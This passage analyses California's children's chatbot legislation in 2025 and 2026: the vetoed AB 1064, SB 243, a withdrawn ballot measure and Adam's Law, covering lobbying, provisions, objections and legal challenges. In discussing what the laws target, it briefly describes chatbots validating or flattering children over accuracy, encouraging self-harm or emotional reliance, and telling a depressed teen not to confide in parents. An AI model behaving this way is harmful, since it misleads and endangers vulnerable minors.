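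The coalition used three examples, about healthy eating, Santa and a dying parent, to argue that even helpful answers could break the law. In the first, a chatbot gives weight-loss tips to a child who has an eating disorder but has not mentioned it. The coalition wrote that the operator would be liable. This is doubtful, because the bill prohibited *encouraging* disordered eating, and ordinary advice to a child with no apparent disorder is not obviously encouragement. The coalition would be right only if a court judged each answer by its possible effect on the most vulnerable child who might read it.

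The second example, a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real, is harder to dismiss because the bill prohibited putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy or the child's safety". A chatbot that answers yes does that, and the bill made no exception for make-believe. The chatbot could suggest asking a parent instead, but the operator would have had to ensure that it always did.

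In the third, a child asks whether a sick parent will die, and the coalition asked whether the chatbot should "coldly provide a factually accurate response". The bill didn't require that. Only false reassurance would have been a problem, so a chatbot could have said that it didn't know and encouraged the child to talk to the other parent or a doctor.

In Axios's *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics also said that the bill would have required factually accurate answers, forcing companies and regulators to decide what is true. That overstates the clause, which prohibited putting validation ahead of accuracy and so did not cover honest mistakes. But proving a violation would still have required establishing the accurate answer, which is easy for a medication dose and very hard for a disputed political or religious question. The legislature could have avoided this problem, and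 the Santa example, by limiting the clause to validation that endangered a child. The prohibitions on self-harm and sexual content did not depend on this clause.

The coalition predicted that operators would exclude minors because of AB 1064's penalties and the risk of private lawsuits. Some probably would have. Character.AI barred minors later in the month of the veto without any such law, after several families had sued it. Companies with general-purpose products kept teenage users but restricted what they could do. The privacy committee's 2026 analysis lists Meta's parental controls, announced four days after the veto, which limited the kinds of chatbots teenagers could use, and Google's stricter content policies for teenagers on Gemini. These companies evidently wanted to keep young users and were willing to build separate settings for them. But they did not face AB 1064's penalties,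 and a strict court ruling could have changed their decision.

The coalition also warned that children would pose as adults, so companies would need intrusive age checks. AB 1064 partly addressed this concern by protecting operators that had reasonably determined a user was not a child. Newsom also signed AB 1043 that day, which requires operating systems and app stores to provide information about users' ages.

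Bauer-Kahan told Axios that AB 1064 targeted chatbots' most harmful characteristics, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would have allowed "educational tools for children, and other safe beneficial uses". She was right about most dedicated educational tools, since a maths tutor that never asks about a pupil's feelings would not have met the bill's definition. Her office's fact sheet, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, described the target as "simply the harmful use cases", but the bill regulated whole products and had no exemption for education. If ChatGPT had failed the bill's test, a child would have lost it for algebra as well as for personal conversations.

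Newsom's point about education therefore depends on the prediction that minors would lose access to general-purpose chatbots. It also applies mainly to adolescents. A 16-year-old may well need practice with AI before starting work, but it is harder to argue that a seven-year-old needs a chatbot that remembers them and asks about their feelings. Megan Stokes of CCIA complained in Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) that the bill treated everyone under 18 alike, while many other technology laws set different rules for teenagers and younger children.

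"Total ban" was an exaggeration, since many chatbots fell outside the bill's definition and operators could have changed others so that they did too. But it was reasonable to worry that companies would withdraw some widely used general-purpose chatbots from minors, especially if courts read the test strictly. Newsom could not rewrite the test himself, and the legislature had adjourned in September.

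The two bills differed in what they required of the operators they covered. SB 243 requires operators to add notices and a protocol, whereas AB 1064 might have forced them to stop offering their products to children. The breadth of the bills' definitions does not explain why Newsom treated them differently. SB 243's definition is, if anything, broader, and TechNet opposed that bill partly because it covered general-purpose models.

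### Reactions

Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed" and accused Newsom of choosing the technology industry over families whose children had died after using AI companions, Lima-Strong reported. She told Axios she was open to discussing a new bill with his administration. Common Sense Media founder James Steyer said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that Newsom had "clearly" been under "tremendous pressure" from the industry. He promised to bring back a stronger bill in 2026, though he welcomed the other child safety laws Newsom had signed. His colleague Danny Weiss told Axios that the group needed to understand the governor's concerns better, since the bill "placed very strict limits". Newsom's office did not respond when Axios asked about the veto, and Axios reported that nobody yet knew what changes would satisfy him.

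Supporters of SB 243 were pleased. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a release from Padilla's office, repeated his prediction that the law's safeguards would become "the bedrock for further regulation". In the same release, Megan Garcia said there was "finally" a law requiring companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts, and she praised leaders who were "not influenced by big tech". Common Sense Media accused Newsom the same day of giving in to big tech. The Transparency Coalition, which had supported both bills, thanked Newsom for what it called an important first step.

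TechNet commended the veto, saying that AB 1064 threatened pupils' access to AI learning tools, crisis response interventions and "potentially life-saving medical treatments". It did not explain how a rule about companion chatbots would affect medical treatment. The American Innovators Network (2025) praised Newsom for rejecting AB 1064's "broad and ambiguous language". CCIA, which had come to support SB 243, told CalMatters that the bill would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products".

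Individual companies' positions are harder to determine. Wong and Christopher reported that Meta opposed AB 1064. Tom Pickett, chief executive of Headspace, which offers a mental health chatbot called Ebb, told Axios that SB 243 struck a "reasonable balance" and might raise standards at companies without proper protocols.

Some press coverage confused the two bills. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* named Padilla as the author of the vetoed bill and said it restricted unpredictable rewards and required reminders every three hours. Those provisions came from versions of SB 243. The governor's list correctly names Bauer-Kahan as AB 1064's author.

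### Did lobbying cause the veto?

Newsom's main argument for vetoing AB 1064 was the same as the industry's main argument, which came first. On 15 September, CCIA said that the bill would keep teenagers from "the tools they will need to compete in the digital economy". Its coalition told legislators that the bill "effectively BANS" access for anyone under 18. TechNet warned in advertisements that "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future". Newsom later wrote that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping AI from them. In its veto request, the coalition also proposed refining the bill in the next session, and Newsom then promised to do much the same.

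Newsom's veto message left out several of the industry coalition's arguments against AB 1064. The coalition had argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional, citing the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It had also objected to private lawsuits and estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. That estimate assumed that most practical uses of AI would become illegal or nearly so and that the state would therefore miss most of AI's economic benefits, which is an implausible result of a bill about children's chatbots.

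Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, asked Newsom on behalf of NetChoice, another technology trade association, to veto five bills. He vetoed AB 1064 and two others, on social media platforms' liability and automated decisions at work. He signed the remaining two, on social media warning labels and age information from app stores. He also signed SB 243 over the objections of TechNet and the American Innovators Network. The industry did not get everything it wanted, but its lobbying could still have decided the outcome for AB 1064.

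The timing and the shared arguments fit more than one explanation. Newsom may have adopted the industry's case under pressure, found it persuasive because part of it was sound, or already held the same view. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and CCIA summarised his reason as concern that the bill was too broadly written. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reported that activists believed companies' threats to leave California had influenced the state's politicians. Common Sense Media's statement cited a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" but did not identify a conversation, promise or threat that changed Newsom's mind. Drafts of the veto message or records of his office's meetings might show why he vetoed AB 1064.

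## What happened after the veto?

On 22 January 2026 the legislature dropped its consideration of Newsom's veto, ending AB 1064 even though both houses had passed it by more than two-thirds. By then the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, had joined OpenAI in trying to put the issue to voters. Within a month, Padilla introduced a new bill.

### The ballot measure

Californians can pass laws by popular vote, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each proposed a ballot initiative on children and AI. On 9 January they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the measure, said it would have required companies to use age assurance, give parents control over their children's use and stop advertising aimed at children. It would also have required them to prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. Steyer called the compromise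 "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

The partnership was unexpected. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, presumably AB 1064. This report is more direct evidence of OpenAI's position in 2025 than the company's membership in TechNet.

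Other advocates disliked both the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it. On 18 March a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups published an open letter titled *Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California*. Children Now, an advocacy group, later wrote that the initiative had "numerous loopholes" and would have been hard to enforce. The process mattered because California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by voters unless they approve the change or the law itself allows it.

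Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, according to a 1 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee did not give a date or the sponsors' reasons, but it noted that both supporters and opponents of the new bill preferred the ordinary legislative process, which is probably part of the reason.

### From two bills to Adam's Law

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The two bills were identical in April, according to a Senate analysis on CalMatters' bill page (2026), and both built on the ballot measure's framework. The three legislators eventually shared authorship of SB 1119, which they named after Adam Raine. The Senate first passed it on 19 May by a vote of 39–0.

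The July version was tougher on operators than the final law in several ways. It would have required annual risk assessments and audits and let families seek punitive damages. On 17 August the Assembly added a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. On 28 August it removed both that duty and the punitive damages, according to the bill summaries on CalMatters' page.

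Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor in the week of those last amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. OpenAI (2026) supported the bill in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the day of the amendments. The timing suggests that the changes helped secure the company's support but does not show who asked for them.

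An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the discussions (*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026). A source described "moments of intense negotiation" but would not identify the most contentious points.

On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill 64–4 and the Senate accepted its amendments 39–0, according to *A Victory for Children*, the bill authors' announcement published by the California Senate. Raine's parents called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September.

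### What the law requires

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In a law firm commentary titled *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the measure to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The measure exempts chatbots that colleges offer solely for education and those that employers provide to their staff.

Operators must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mainly rely on the signal that AB 1043 requires operating systems and app stores to send, which places a user in one of four age brackets. Browsers might not send that signal, in which case operators must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires them to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. The attorney general's proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic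 proof of age, but not a user's own statement.

An operator that skips age checks would have to apply the child settings to adults too, and could relax the parental defaults only for users it actually knew to be adults. Few general-purpose services are likely to skip the checks, because the defaults include a two-hour daily limit.

The chaptered text, the version filed as law and reproduced by GovBuddy, sets these main duties for operators that admit children:

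- **Risk assessment:** before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, evaluate its risks to children, document the methods and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
- **Crisis support:** refer children to a suicide hotline or similar service, and take further action when there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm.
- **Default settings:** limit each continuous session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, turn off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.
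- **Harmful outputs:** take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output.
- **Advertising and data:** do not target advertisements using personal information from a child's chats, and do not sell that information.

Only a parent can change the default settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. But for users aged 16 or 17, an operator may turn on memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. OpenAI had argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and support longer learning projects. The final text partly reflects that argument for older teenagers, but children under 16 still need a parent to turn memory on.

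The rule on notifying parents is weaker than some coverage suggested. An operator that finds an imminent threat of self-harm can either alert a parent or give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, wrote that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

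Adam's Law restores the independent audits that Padilla gave up in SB 243. Operators already in the market must have their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

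The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful outputs. They cannot sue under the law merely because an operator skipped an audit or misused a child's data. A claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

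Adam's Law also amends SB 243 by deleting its three duties towards known minors: the automatic AI disclosure, the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexual content. It keeps SB 243's self-harm protocol, notice for chatbots that could pass for human, general warning about minors, annual reports and private right of action.

The dates appear to leave a six-month gap. The deletion has no separate date, so it should take effect with the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties begin on 1 July. Unless another statute covers the gap, operators will have no specific duty under either law during that time to send minors break reminders or prevent sexual content. The age assurance rule starts in January, before most of the protections that depend on it.

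### Reasonable measures instead of foreseeable capability

AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behavior. Under Adam's Law, an operator can offer the chatbot but must take reasonable measures to prevent the listed outputs. Foreseeability does not determine whether children can use the product, but in the risk assessment the operator must still look for reasonably foreseeable harms and mitigate them.

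Suppose a chatbot with well-tested safeguards once tells a 15-year-old not to discuss her depression with her parents. On a strict reading of AB 1064, that reply would have been strong evidence that the operator should not have offered her the chatbot. Under Adam's Law, the operator could defend itself by showing that it had tested for such replies, trained the model against them and monitored for failures. A court would have to decide whether those measures were reasonable, because the law does not specify how much testing is enough.

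| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots covered | Must show memory, unprompted emotional questions and ongoing personal dialogue | Capable of meeting social needs, as in SB 243 |
| Test | Not foreseeably capable of six kinds of conduct | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output |
| Sycophancy | Validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context |
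| Emotional attachment | Not listed in the final text | Romantic interest, claims of a special relationship, encouraging emotional reliance |
| Public penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation |
| Families' damages | Actual and punitive | Actual |
| Independent audits | None | Every two years, with a temporary exemption for smaller companies |

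The new wording on sycophancy resolves the problem raised by the industry's Santa example. A chatbot that tells a seven-year-old that Santa is real is not flattering the child, and no court has to decide what is true. But the flattery clause would not cover a chatbot that agreed with a teenager's dangerous delusion without praising the teenager. Other clauses would apply if the reply encouraged self-harm or emotional reliance.

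In other respects, Adam's Law is broader than AB 1064. It again addresses emotional attachment, which Bauer-Kahan's bill stopped covering in September 2025, and it can cover chatbots that never ask unprompted emotional questions. The law may still not apply to chatbots without memory, because Eichen and Leong read its definition as requiring the ability to recall a user's past interactions. But an operator that merely turns memory off by default for children must still give them the law's other protections.

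The law answers Newsom's main objection to AB 1064 by letting operators serve minors without guaranteeing that their chatbots never fail. Companies still have a reason to exclude minors, because those that do avoid the time limits, risk assessments and audits. Forlini reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. That slightly overstates the exemption, since a company that bars minors must still check users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

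### OpenAI's support and the remaining objections

OpenAI announced its support for the bill on the day of the final votes. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, endorsed age assurance, risk assessments, audits, parental tools and limits on advertising. O'Leary did not mention families' right to sue and wrote that further study could "help improve key provisions". Forlini noted that a year earlier the company had argued against state-by-state regulation and spoken favourably of a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

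In July, trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA had opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended. They objected to annual assessments and audits, punitive damages, a subjective definition of sycophancy and overlap with SB 243. The American Innovators Network added that the costs would hurt startups most.

The final text met many of these objections. It dropped the annual assessments, punitive damages and the disputed definition, removed overlapping parts of SB 243 and delayed audits for smaller companies. But it kept the category of severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", which the associations considered nearly impossible to apply across such different ages. It also kept the time limits, which TechNet thought unsuitable for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The July list of positions predates the August amendments, so it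 does not show whether the associations still opposed the bill when it passed.

Some children's advocates wanted a stricter bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the April version because it did not prohibit emotional manipulation that keeps children returning to a chatbot. By July the institute was offering support if the bill borrowed from a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. The final text bars simulated romance and claims of a special relationship but still allows a chatbot to act as a friend.

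The free-speech dispute concerned whether the state can restrict what a chatbot tells a child. The American Innovators Network argued that the sycophancy rule in the July version of the bill was vague enough to invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that AI has no speech rights, and that its output may be too remote from any person's choices to count as the company's speech. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. They also cited the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, which a Florida judge had refused to dismiss on First Amendment grounds and which later settled.

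The staff acknowledged that courts were only beginning to consider the question. They also argued that the bill mostly targeted content that an adult could be held criminally or civilly liable for saying to a child. That argument is convincing for sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, but not for flattery or claims of consciousness, because an adult who flatters a child breaks no law. Those clauses seem more open to a constitutional challenge.

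Age assurance raises a separate privacy problem. The AB 1043 signal reveals only an age bracket, but adults who use a chatbot in a browser may have to scan their face or show identification. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's widely reported veto request was about AB 1709, the social media law that Newsom signed the same day, not Adam's Law.

At the signing, Newsom spoke about parents who could not compete with engineers and algorithms. "You feel like you're a lousy parent," he said. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) quotes his written statement, which put safety ahead of industry more plainly than his 2025 messages had: "Innovation comes with responsibility and protecting our children comes first." In ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), Bauer-Kahan compared chatbots and social media with cribs and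 car seats, which manufacturers must design to be safe. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before most of Adam's Law begins to apply.

### SB 243 in its first year

There is little evidence of how well SB 243 has worked. In July 2026, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA wrote that nobody had yet "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced" the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 300. The associations were arguing against a stricter version, so they had an interest in calling the existing law untested. There are no official figures to check their claim against, because operators' first annual reports are not due until July 2027.

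OpenAI changed its products considerably over the same period. O'Leary listed parental controls, age prediction and rules against romantic engagement with minors. On 18 August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which includes break reminders and applies automatically when the company's system estimates that a user is under 18. O'Leary presented these changes as part of the company's own approach to youth safety. SB 243 may have contributed to them, as may the lawsuits and the negotiations over Adam's Law. OpenAI had announced its first parental controls before Newsom signed SB 243.

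It is also unclear whether reminding users that a chatbot is not human does much good. Research quoted in the privacy committee's July analysis found that many users know this when they reflect on it but still find the relationship meaningful. Minnesota's attorney general similarly warned that companies design chatbots to seem human despite the reminders in their products. Both suggest that a reminder alone will not end an attachment. Neither source tested how a reminder affects a distressed teenager, so neither shows whether it helps, does nothing or makes the teenager feel more alone.

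Adam's Law keeps periodic, age-appropriate reminders for children but doesn't specify how often they must appear. Its one-hour session limit will probably matter more, because a teenager who reaches it has to stop. Under SB 243, a teenager can dismiss a reminder after three hours and keep chatting.

### Courts and Congress

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no lawsuit against Adam's Law. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over AB 1709, the law on addictive social media features (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 6 November 2026). The companies base their complaints on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

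A chatbot company could make the same First Amendment argument, especially against the rules on flattery and time limits. Section 230 would probably help it less, since a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system rather than from another user. If a court struck down one part of Adam's Law, the rest could stay in effect, because the legislature made its provisions severable.

Congress could also override state laws on chatbots. Forlini reported that some congressional Republicans and the Trump White House sought a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary was still describing California as acting "in the absence of federal action". Adam's Law says it does not require operators to violate federal law, but that clause would not protect the law's other requirements if Congress overrode them.
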